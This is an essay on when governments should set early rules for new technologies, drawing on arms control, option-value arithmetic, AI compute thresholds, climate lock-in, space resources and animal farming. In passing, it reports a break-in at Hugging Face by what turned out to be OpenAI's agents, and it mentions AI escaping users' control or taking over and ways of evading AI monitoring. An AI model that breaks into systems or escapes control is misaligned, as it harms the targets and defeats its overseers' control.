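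Another check is to follow a group of norms that governments adopted together, before anyone knew which would last. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned three new kinds of weapon: projectiles that spread poison gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. Only the ban on expanding bullets kept a weapon off the battlefield. The delegates had not foreseen how hard it would be to defend cities against aircraft. They had banned gas only in projectiles, so in 1915 Germany released it from canisters.

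Three cases with one success make a tiny sample, but a less biased one than a list of famous treaties. The surviving ban also covers a useful weapon. Police forces use expanding bullets because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Armies have mostly gone without them for over a century, which suggests that a norm can occasionally outweigh a moderate military advantage.

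### Which norms last?

Military value is the most important factor in Scharre and Lamberth's review of past attempts at arms control. States will accept limits on a cruel weapon if they can win without it, but they rarely give up a decisive one. A weapon's military value can also change after states sign. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack.

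Simple rules have lasted better than complicated ones. The main powers in the Second World War did not use gas against one another on the battlefield, partly because "no gas" was a rule everyone could recognise. Rules for submarines were much harder to follow. Treaties in the 1930s required them to warn merchant ships and make sure the crews were safe, but a surfaced submarine was easy to sink and had no room for passengers. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its submarines to ignore such limits.

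Having few parties helps a treaty limit a valuable weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers for 14 years, until Japan let it lapse. The Cold War treaties with the most thorough inspections had only two parties at first, and Miars and colleagues attribute their strength to both sides having similar forces and similar reasons to demand access. Campaigning governments can get a treaty faster by leaving out reluctant powers, but the treaty then has less effect on those powers. According to Tefera and colleagues, 111 countries signed the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since.

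Each side must also be able to see whether the other is complying, though this does not always require inspectors. A battleship under construction is hard to hide, but a germ laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory. States that comply usually fear that the other side would retaliate in kind if they broke the rules. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale during the Second World War, but did not use it against armies that could have gassed its own troops.

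Advanced AI lacks most of these advantages. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts AI's extreme military and economic value with the limited usefulness of chemical and biological weapons. Many companies and countries can build AI systems, and the same model may have civilian and military uses. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think that a ban on all military AI is impractical but that governments could agree to prohibit particular uses. The record supports an early ban on particular uses more than it supports an early promise by the leading country not to exploit its lead.

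## When is it better to wait before setting a norm?

People who write rules for a young technology know little about its effects, so they may set a mistaken norm that lasts for decades. Waiting lets them learn more, but the chance to agree may pass. Delay makes most sense when people are learning quickly, they are likely to still be able to agree later, and an early mistake would be hard to correct.

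### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can steer it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Much of this difficulty arises because other things come to depend on the technology. A city that has spread out around the car, for example, can't give up cars without also changing its housing, shops and public transport.

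Collingridge advised people to make decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He recommended keeping several technical options available, choosing systems in which an error does little damage, and preferring small units to large ones, even though small units give up economies of scale. He applied these ideas to high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, where long lead times and heavy investment made mistakes expensive to fix.

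The same test applies to norms. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for what it takes to remedy a mistaken decision, which for a rule is mostly the time and political effort needed to change it. A mistake in the Outer Space Treaty would have been much harder to remove than one in the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA. The NIH soon relaxed its rules, while governments have barely changed the treaty since 1967.

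Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power would influence decisions about it. His advice is also hard to follow when nobody can break a decision into small steps. He recommended avoiding such decisions, but a government facing a rival's AI takeoff may not be able to avoid them.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats risks from scientific research itself as one of the easier kinds to manage, which fits the record of the Asilomar rules. The harder kinds include risks from technologies with diffuse, poorly defined capabilities, a description that suits general-purpose AI.

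### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem, asking when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Once developers build on it, better information comes too late to help. A project can therefore be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. The same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with an average forecast will make irreversible choices too often. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

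Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected profit in today's money is $600 if the company builds now and $773 if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. So the company should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

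This theory favours reversible choices, not inaction. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the cautious course is to leave the land undeveloped, which a government would usually ensure by banning construction. If companies keep building a new technology while governments wait to regulate it, waiting may be the irreversible choice.

### A worked example

Suppose governments can adopt a binding rule now. It has a 60 per cent chance of being right, which would bring a benefit of 10, and a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, which would cost 8. The rule is worth

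0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.

If governments wait, they will discover the right rule. But there is a probability q that the window closes first, at a cost of 10. Waiting is therefore worth

(1 − q) × 10 − q × 10 = 10 − 20q.

This is more than 2.8 if q is below 0.36. But if governments can revise the early rule, so that an error costs only 2, acting now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2,

and waiting is better only if q is below 0.24.

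How long governments should wait depends on how quickly the window is closing. If it has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, waiting up to four years for the answer is better than adopting the rigid rule now, but they should wait only up to two years if they could adopt the revisable rule instead. They should also wait less time if they would learn less by waiting. If the later rule had only an 80 per cent chance of being right, and a mistake in it still meant a loss of 8, waiting would be better than the rigid rule only if q were below 0.22.

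The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two people could agree on everything except q and still disagree about whether to wait. Someone who expects an AI takeoff within a few years will choose a high q, while someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes decades will choose a low one.

### How thresholds for AI training went out of date

AI law already has a rule that later developments made outdated. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face extra duties if training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting the computing used in pretraining because this figure tracked the known relationship between computing and ability, and regulators would not have to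 remeasure a model after every adjustment.

Six weeks after the AI Act came into force in August 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model whose answers improved when it used more computing power to produce them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting this extra computing into its equivalent in pretraining:

equivalent pretraining = actual pretraining × (increase in computing per answer)^0.7

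By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, could match one at the threshold by using about 27 times as much computing per answer. With 10,000 times as much, it would perform like a model trained with almost 10²⁷ operations. The rule has limits, because many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point and the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. But Ord noted that developers were quickly finding ways to use more computing.

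Training also changed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training computing when officials drafted the AI Act. By 2025, a small amount of reasoning training after pretraining could achieve far more than before. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, its probable base model. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o. A threshold based on total operations gives both kinds of training the same weight.

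Meanwhile, more models were crossing the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. No single new threshold would fix both problems, because raising it would exempt more of the capable models trained with relatively little compute, while lowering it would include more ordinary ones.

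Thresholds still have some advantages. Epoch AI points out that developers plan their computing before training starts and that auditors can check it afterwards. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers thresholds useful for a first screening of models but insufficient on their own. Ansari also assessed twenty ways of monitoring or restricting models in use. Commercial technology exists for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that wants to evade control. Legislators who waited until 2026 would therefore have known more about the threshold's weaknesses but still lacked a complete replacement.

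The AI Act also limits the harm from a bad threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue for an exemption. On the worked example's scale, these provisions bring the harm from an error closer to 2 than to 8.

### Evidence that may arrive too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting on too little evidence and waiting too long for more. It is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge assumed that a technology's effects would eventually become clear. With AI, companies may replace a generation of models before researchers finish studying it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Evidence on risks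 was emerging much more slowly.

Developers can respond to inconclusive tests with precautions that are easy to relax if they prove unnecessary, as several companies did in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological weapons. Legislators find it harder to reverse course, so they have more reason to wait for evidence.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that campaigners for AI safety acted too soon. ChatGPT's release gave them political attention before most of the dangers they feared had appeared, so they proposed rules for systems that did not yet exist. The rules would have imposed costs immediately, while any benefits would have come later and been hard to notice. Leicht thinks the campaign also lost credibility. Some politicians developed a more urgent fear of AI-designed pathogens than the evidence then justified. In California, many opponents of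 the safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 still opposed it after its supporters made concessions.

Leicht would have put more effort into public institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which build expertise and meet less resistance than regulation. Later events support part of this advice. The British institute already had staff and tests in place when models became capable of serious cyberattacks in 2026. California also passed a narrower law a year after the veto, so the defeat had not ruled out later legislation there.

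But some of the hypothetical systems soon became real. Leicht's examples included AI that could assist large cyberattacks or escape its users' control. Nineteen months after the essay appeared, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents. To have a law in place by then, a legislature as slow as the EU was with its AI Act would have had to start well before the evidence was clear. Leicht accepts that the case for waiting is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller incidents as a warning.

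### Ord on when to do the work

Preparation and rule-making can happen at different times. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asks when people should work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. His main reason for working later is that people see distant problems less clearly, which he calls "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that another risk mattered more, or that others would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

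Four other considerations favour an early start. The examples in the table apply them to norms.

| Consideration | Favours working | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Later | Setting a numerical limit for models that nobody has built |
| Course setting | Earlier | Working out whether a treaty should cover chips, models or uses |
| Self-improvement | Earlier | Training inspectors |
| Growth | Earlier | Recruiting more experts and supportive governments |
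| Serial depth | Earlier | Allowing time for talks, then ratification, then inspections |

The benefits of early growth can far outweigh the disadvantage of knowing less about what will be needed later. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its purpose or collapse. General resources such as money and political influence are also safer to build up early, because people can redirect them when they learn more.

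Serial depth means that some stages can't begin until others are complete, just as builders can't start the tenth floor before the ninth is built. Ord is least sure about this one, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Serial depth probably matters more for treaties, which usually take years to negotiate and years more to come into force. Diplomats may therefore have to begin while the problem is still unclear.

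Ord's advice also depends on how much time is left. In 2014 he cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more research on specific risks after that. That decade is over, and OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that timetable is even roughly right, Ord's reasoning favours moving from general preparation to drafting specific rules.

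### When an early norm entrenches a mistake

The US Constitution shows how early rules can preserve the values of those who write them. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, with no time limit. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The duty to return escaped slaves remained in the Constitution until the country abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war. The expiry date made the import provision much easier to end, though it did not make it just. AI officials loyal to the original text might have made the duty to return escaped slaves almost impossible to remove.

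Early rules can also entrench bad science. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe's laboratory depended on money from companies involved in making leaded petrol. When few people understand a technology, those who do often work for the companies that sell it. Collingridge therefore wanted experts with different interests to criticise one another openly.

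Established companies may gain from rules that burden their smaller rivals more. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law began in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

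AI rules need not have this effect. A threshold based on training costs exempts most small developers. But a requirement for expensive tests may suit companies that already run them, and Leicht notes that opponents attacked some safety proposals on these grounds. The danger is greatest when an early norm gives existing companies or countries a permanent privilege, such as a licence that newcomers can't obtain.

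### Do people use review clauses?

Norms about procedure require less foresight than norms about outcomes. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, is useful whether the next incident involves hacking or biology. But a badly chosen procedure can do lasting harm, as the consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons shows. When diplomats are unsure what a treaty should contain, they should therefore take particular care over how its members can change it.

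The AI Act contains such a procedure. It requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). In 2025 a Commission spokesperson said the threshold should change over time, pointing to the many models above it and to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reached frontier performance with less computing (Out-Law, *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July 2026.

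Yet the EU changed other parts of the Act quickly. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. That took 250 days, far less time than the original Act took.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision achieved. Fazlioglu describes many of the amendments as significant, though they leave the Act's structure intact. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. Some delay was probably unavoidable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Even so, the episode suggests that legislators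 revise a rule faster when it is about to impose costs than when it has merely become less accurate.

A review clause is worth less if people might not use it. In the worked example, if there is only a 50% chance that governments will correct a mistaken rule, the average loss from an error rises from 2 to 5. This lowers the value of acting now from 5.2 to 4, and waiting is better if q is below 0.30.

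The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a more successful review procedure. Countries first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The protocol requires regular scientific assessments, and a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on gases already covered without a new round of ratification. Affordable substitutes also helped countries phase out the gases faster.

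Expiry dates force a decision, but they work better when someone has the job of preparing it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, about three dozen American states passed laws that would close public agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. Several later abandoned the system because the reviews took so much time. Texas, which has a permanent commission with its own staff, kept its system and has abolished about 40 agencies outright. Without such preparation, legislators may renew a measure out of habit, as they often do with emergency powers.

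A rule with an expiry date can also become permanent, or lapse and leave no rule in place. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The extension kept the treaty in force, but countries without nuclear weapons lost an opportunity to demand faster disarmament in return for renewing it. New START, by contrast, expired in 2026 without a replacement.

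### Temporary moratoria

A temporary moratorium can keep the window open while people learn. In the worked example, suppose that the chance of the window closing is 40 per cent. Simply waiting is then worth only 2, less than either early rule. A moratorium that costs 1 and reduces that chance to 10 per cent is worth

10 − 1 − 20 × 0.1 = 7,

which is better than even the revisable rule. The result depends on the moratorium holding. One that binds only careful developers might cost just as much and leave the 40 per cent chance almost unchanged.

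The scientists' pause on recombinant DNA experiments held and ended within months, partly because they had already planned the meeting that would decide what came next. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and promised to reassess the pause by 1990, but the moratorium is still in force. Many conservationists regard that as a success, but Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. By then the dispute was as much about whether anyone should kill whales as about how many there were, so more data could not settle it. Governments considering a moratorium on a technology would need to agree at the start what evidence would end it and what happens if they disagree about that evidence at the review.

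## Does the argument apply to slower-moving problems?

Governments may have less time than they expect to make rules for climate change, space settlement and animal farming. These problems develop over decades or longer, but the speed at which harm arrives is a poor guide to how soon the chance to prevent it will close. A company that orders a coal plant does little harm that year, but it creates a reason to burn coal for decades. In the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, share prices collapsed within minutes, yet the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards.

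Space travel is an extreme example. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss sending tiny probes to other stars at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Such a probe would take just over ten years to reach a star ten light years away, arriving about five weeks after light sent at the same moment. A rival who set off six weeks later could never get there first, even at the speed of light. Although the journey takes a decade, anyone who wanted to stop the probe would have to act very soon after launch.

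### Carbon lock-in

Most climate deadlines come from equipment. Unruh (2000) argues in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that industrial economies came to depend on fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions developed together, each making the other harder to replace. For example, cheap electricity encouraged people to buy appliances. Rising demand then justified larger plants with lower costs, and regulators who had to keep the supply reliable approved more of them. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues consider this kind of path dependence especially prone to entrenchment because energy equipment is so expensive and long-lasting.

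Carbon lock-in is weaker than the permanent social orders that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because a government can pay to close a coal plant early. The warming is much harder to undo, because temperatures would stay roughly level for centuries after emissions stopped unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air.

In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that the power plants, factories, vehicles and boilers in use in 2018 would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their remaining lifetimes if owners ran them as they had in the past. Including planned power plants raised the total to 850 billion. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gives the amounts the world can still emit for an even chance of staying within each of three warming limits.

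| Warming limit | Carbon dioxide left to emit | Years at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 billion tonnes | 4 |
| 1.7°C | 525 billion tonnes | 12 |
| 2°C | 1,055 billion tonnes | 25 |

The world emitted about 300 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide between 2018 and 2025. Even if all of it came from equipment that existed in 2018, that equipment would emit about 360 billion tonnes more, twice the budget for 1.5°C. The IPCC's estimates of the equipment's total emissions from 2018 onward range from 460 to 890 billion tonnes, and at the low end the remainder would be slightly smaller than the budget. But companies have built many more plants since 2018, and fossil emissions reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025).

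A plant's lifetime sets the deadline for deciding whether to build it:

last year to order = target year − lifetime − construction time

Suppose a government wants no fossil emissions by 2050. If petrol cars last 15 years, it can allow sales until 2035. If coal plants run for 40 years and take four to build, the last year to order one was 2006. A coal plant that opens in 2030 would have to close halfway through its life or capture its emissions. A government that misses the ordering deadline can still meet the target, but it then has to overcome opposition from owners, workers and lenders who have something to lose.

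Increasing returns can also help replace fossil fuels. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price per watt of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, falling by about 20 per cent with each doubling of installed capacity. A country that waits can buy cheaper panels, but only because others bought them when they were expensive. If every country had waited, the price would have fallen much less.

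### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even without further warming. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) reviews the evidence and gives a best estimate of 1.5°C for the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, with a possible range of 0.8°C to 3°C. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, so it may already have passed the threshold or still be well short of it.

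That collapse would probably take thousands of years once it starts. A slow response gives people some room for error, because a system can cross its threshold and still recover if temperatures fall quickly enough. Coral reefs can die within about a decade, so they have almost no such margin.

A single deadline is misleading because the threshold is uncertain. If Greenland's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between today's 1.4°C and 3°C, each further tenth of a degree adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Present emissions add roughly 0.02°C of warming a year. Ordinary climate damage also grows steadily with warming. Preventing further warming is therefore worthwhile at every temperature, including after the world has missed a target.

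### Who may own resources in space?

The first country to build a large industry in space could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the resources elsewhere are vast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the danger to Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when better weapons helped it increase its territory about 50-fold. Russia still draws much of its power from that land.

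The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans territorial claims but does not specify who owns extracted material. SRI (2025), which submitted comments to the UN talks, points out that the later Moon Treaty bars ownership only of resources still "in place". No major space power has ratified that treaty. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan already let their companies own what they extract. SRI wants the UN to confirm that extraction is not appropriation, because investors need certainty. However, the Moon's useful ice seems to be concentrated in dark craters near the poles, and a company that could take all the ice from a crater would have little need to own the ground.

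A UN working group is drafting principles for space resource activities. In April 2026 its chair reported that it would hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and aim for consensus by 2027 (United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). States still disagreed in 2025 about what counts as a "space resource", according to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). The July 2025 draft put square brackets around disputed wording, including "exclusively" in a phrase about peaceful purposes (Freeland and Ahmed, *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*). Another bracketed passage, published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA, would make clear that the principles create no legally binding obligations.

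Governments had also proposed a large space conference, UNISPACE IV, for July 2027. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the UN space committee could not agree in June 2026 to hold it. The committee, which has 110 member states and decides by consensus, also failed to adopt a report of its own session, which left it without an agreed work schedule for 2027. One dispute was over whether its documents should use the term "developing countries". The major new agreements that MacAskill and Moorhouse expected by about 2027 therefore look more likely to be voluntary principles than a treaty, if governments reach any at all.

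Governments could still agree on international rules if they missed the 2027 date, because nobody is yet mining the Moon or asteroids commercially. The greater risk is that companies invest under national laws and then resist any international rule that would reduce the value of those investments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources could take effect once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, the two would be equal in under seven years. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty could take most of that time, so governments would need to agree on the rule before the space economy reached the 1 per cent threshold.

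They would also have to define the trigger carefully. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, already about 0.5 per cent of world output. Most of that was for satellite services and equipment used on Earth, which have little to do with a race for resources.

### Animal farming

Industrial animal farming is already causing harm, so it is too late to prevent it from becoming established. Debt entrenches the system because farmers borrow to build sheds that take many years to pay off. Breeding entrenches it further. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite figures showing that meat chickens grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s, and that hens can lay up to 300 eggs a year, compared with 10 to 15 for their wild ancestors. Giving these birds more space does not change their bodies, so reform may also require new breeding stock.

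Trade makes it harder for one country to act alone. Britain banned narrow stalls for breeding pigs in 1999, 14 years before an EU-wide restriction took effect, and its pig herd shrank sharply over the next few years. Disease and a strong pound contributed, but British farmers were also competing with imports from farms that still used stalls. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit a country's freedom to exclude such imports. In a 2014 case about seal products, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that concern for animals could justify a ban, but they faulted how the EU had applied its ban.

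Octopus farming offers a test of whether it is easier to act before an industry grows. Washington State passed the first ban on 13 March 2024, as Gutzman describes in *Washington State Enacts World’s First Legislation to Ban Octopus Farming*. California followed that September and also banned the sale of farmed octopus. Its senate approved the bill unanimously, according to SeafoodSource's *California becomes second US state to ban octopus farming*. By contrast, when EU governments banned the barest cages for hens in 1999, they gave farmers until 2012 to comply, and 13 countries still had not fully done so by the deadline.

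Washington's regulation of salmon farming is a closer comparison because it involves the same state. In 2017 a salmon farm there collapsed and released up to about 260,000 fish. The next year the legislature voted to phase out farming non-native fish in open-water pens. The company switched to another species and went to court when the state refused to renew its leases. Washington did not ban all commercial fish farming in such pens until 2025.

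The octopus bans had little economic cost, partly because they may have changed little. Neither state had a commercial octopus farm to close, and it is unclear whether anyone would have built one. Spain is a harder case, because the seafood company Nueva Pescanova had spent eight years learning to farm octopuses there. It planned to invest €65 million and create 300 jobs, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Nueva Pescanova withdraws plans for the world's first octopus farm*. The company gave up the plan in July 2026, although no national ban was in force, and blamed longer administrative deadlines and uncertainty over permits (The Fish Site). Protesters had opposed the farm for years, but the company's stated reasons do not show how much the protests influenced its decision.

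Mexico may be a better test. A senator introduced a bill on 25 February 2026 to ban the farming of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, following a similar proposal in Chile (Mexico Daily Post's *Why Mexico is seeking to ban octopus farms* (2026)). That headline describes the industry as one that does not yet exist, but the bill cites deaths and cannibalism at an operating farm, according to Food Ingredients First's *Mexico joins global movement to ban octopus farming amid mortality rate revelations*. Fishing communities already supply Mexico's octopus, so the bill would protect an established industry as well as the animals.

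Existing farmers can use early bans too. Italy banned meat grown from animal cells in 2023, and Florida and Alabama followed in 2024, when almost nobody was selling it. Supporters presented the bans partly as protection for farmers. As with octopus farming, acting early was politically easy because the new industry had few workers or customers to defend it. Weak opposition makes an early norm easier to pass, but it is not evidence that the norm is right. If cell-grown meat could have replaced some factory farming, these bans may prolong the suffering that the octopus bans aim to prevent.

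### Legal standing and digital minds

Most legal systems treat animals as property, so animals cannot bring a case and depend on people to enforce the laws that protect them. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that an elephant called Happy had no right to challenge her confinement in a zoo. The majority warned that a different ruling could disrupt property rights and farming, so the size of the existing industry had become a reason not to change the law. The same year, Ecuador's constitutional court recognised that animals can hold rights, so the question remains open elsewhere.

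MacAskill and Moorhouse see a parallel between chickens and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. Breeders shaped chickens for productivity, and the chickens had no say. AI companies could similarly train systems to prefer servitude or to deny being sentient, whether or not they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards for any sentient digital mind, such as being able to express its interests accurately and to refuse a task for good reason. Companies would find these standards easier to adopt before building businesses around systems that cannot refuse.

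The parallel between chickens and AI systems is weakest on the evidence that they can suffer. Biologists have good grounds for thinking that chickens can, but nobody knows what would make an AI system conscious. Granting AI systems the wrong rights could also be dangerous. Giving every copy of a system a vote would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest, and wider freedoms could make an AI takeover easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore call for research into which rights would be desirable, not for as many rights as possible.

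Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have already passed laws against granting legal personhood to animals or AI. A later legislature can repeal them, but anyone who wants repeal will have to win a new vote, while opponents of AI rights can keep the laws in place without one.

### Antimicrobial resistance

Some slow problems have no deadline. Bacteria evolve resistance as people and farms use antibiotics, which makes infections harder to treat. A study in *The Lancet* (2024) estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and forecast 1.91 million a year by 2050. The damage builds up drug by drug, and no single event would make a global rule on antibiotic use pointless.

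Some of the damage is reversible. In 1995, Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers gave animals to speed up growth. Over the next five years, the share of samples of one chicken gut bacterium that were resistant to related drugs fell from 73 per cent to 6 per cent. But in Britain, doctors cut prescriptions of an older group of antibiotics by 97 per cent during the 1990s, and resistance in *E. coli* at a London hospital did not fall. Genes for resistance to several drugs often travel together, so continued use of one drug can preserve resistance to another.

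The case for acting soon on antibiotics rests on the harm done by each year of delay, which may be very large. It holds even if the chance to act is not about to disappear.

### The risk of false urgency

Deadlines get politicians' attention, but a false one can do serious harm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did kill many people in that decade, but food production grew much faster than Ehrlich expected. Fear of overpopulation helped justify a campaign in India during the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977, in which the government sterilised millions of people, many under pressure or by force. Sterilisation is hard to reverse, so the government's haste did lasting harm.

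Deadlines can also discourage action once they pass. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama and colleagues argue that treating 2030 as the last chance to save the climate could encourage either desperate measures or despair. It may also damage trust in scientists when the date passes without catastrophe. The carbon budget for 1.5°C is calculated from a chosen limit, and people who mistake it for a countdown to collapse may conclude that acting after the deadline is pointless.

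False urgency also takes attention from problems with real deadlines. Suppose a foreign ministry has one team of negotiators, and each treaty takes them three years. They have three years left to settle one problem and thirty to settle another that is twice as serious. If they start with the first, they can settle both. If campaigners convince them that the larger problem is equally urgent, they will start with that one and miss the deadline for the other. Diplomatic time can be this scarce. Martinez reports that a shortage of UN funds cut the space committee's 2026 session from eight days to seven and limited most statements to three minutes.

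The objection is to presenting a steady loss as a closing window, because a steady loss justifies sustained spending, while a closing window may justify agreeing to an imperfect rule before it shuts. Few people would use this to argue for ignoring slow problems.

### Would faster progress shorten the deadlines?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that an intelligence explosion could make seemingly distant problems urgent. They give the example of fusion plants, whose waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees if they produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth. People now use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of that sunlight, so energy use would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach that level. This would take about 430 years at 2 per cent growth a year, but just over 12 years if energy use doubled every year.

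Faster progress would shorten some deadlines but not others. It could bring the first mission to another star forward by centuries, while the principles for space would still need the consent of 110 states. It might give governments longer to deal with climate change by making clean energy or carbon removal cheaper, unless it increased energy use even faster. New antibiotics could offset some resistance, though clinical trials would still delay them. Biology also limits how quickly octopus farming can develop, since Nueva Pescanova had to raise five generations of octopuses to develop its method.

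The possibility of rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for early rules mainly where technology brings the irreversible event closer. It supports drafting rules for space settlement now, perhaps with a trigger, even if most people expect settlement to be centuries away. The case for rushing a permanent rule on antibiotics or farm animals gets much weaker support from it.

### A test for any problem

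Four questions help to separate a real deadline from a general sense of urgency.

1. What event would close the window, and what would become impossible or much more expensive afterwards?
2. When is that event likely, and how long would it take to agree on a rule and carry it out? Subtracting the second from the first gives the latest date to start.
3. Would a mistaken rule be easier to undo than the event itself?
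4. What observation would show that the deadline was wrong, and what other work would have to wait in the meantime?

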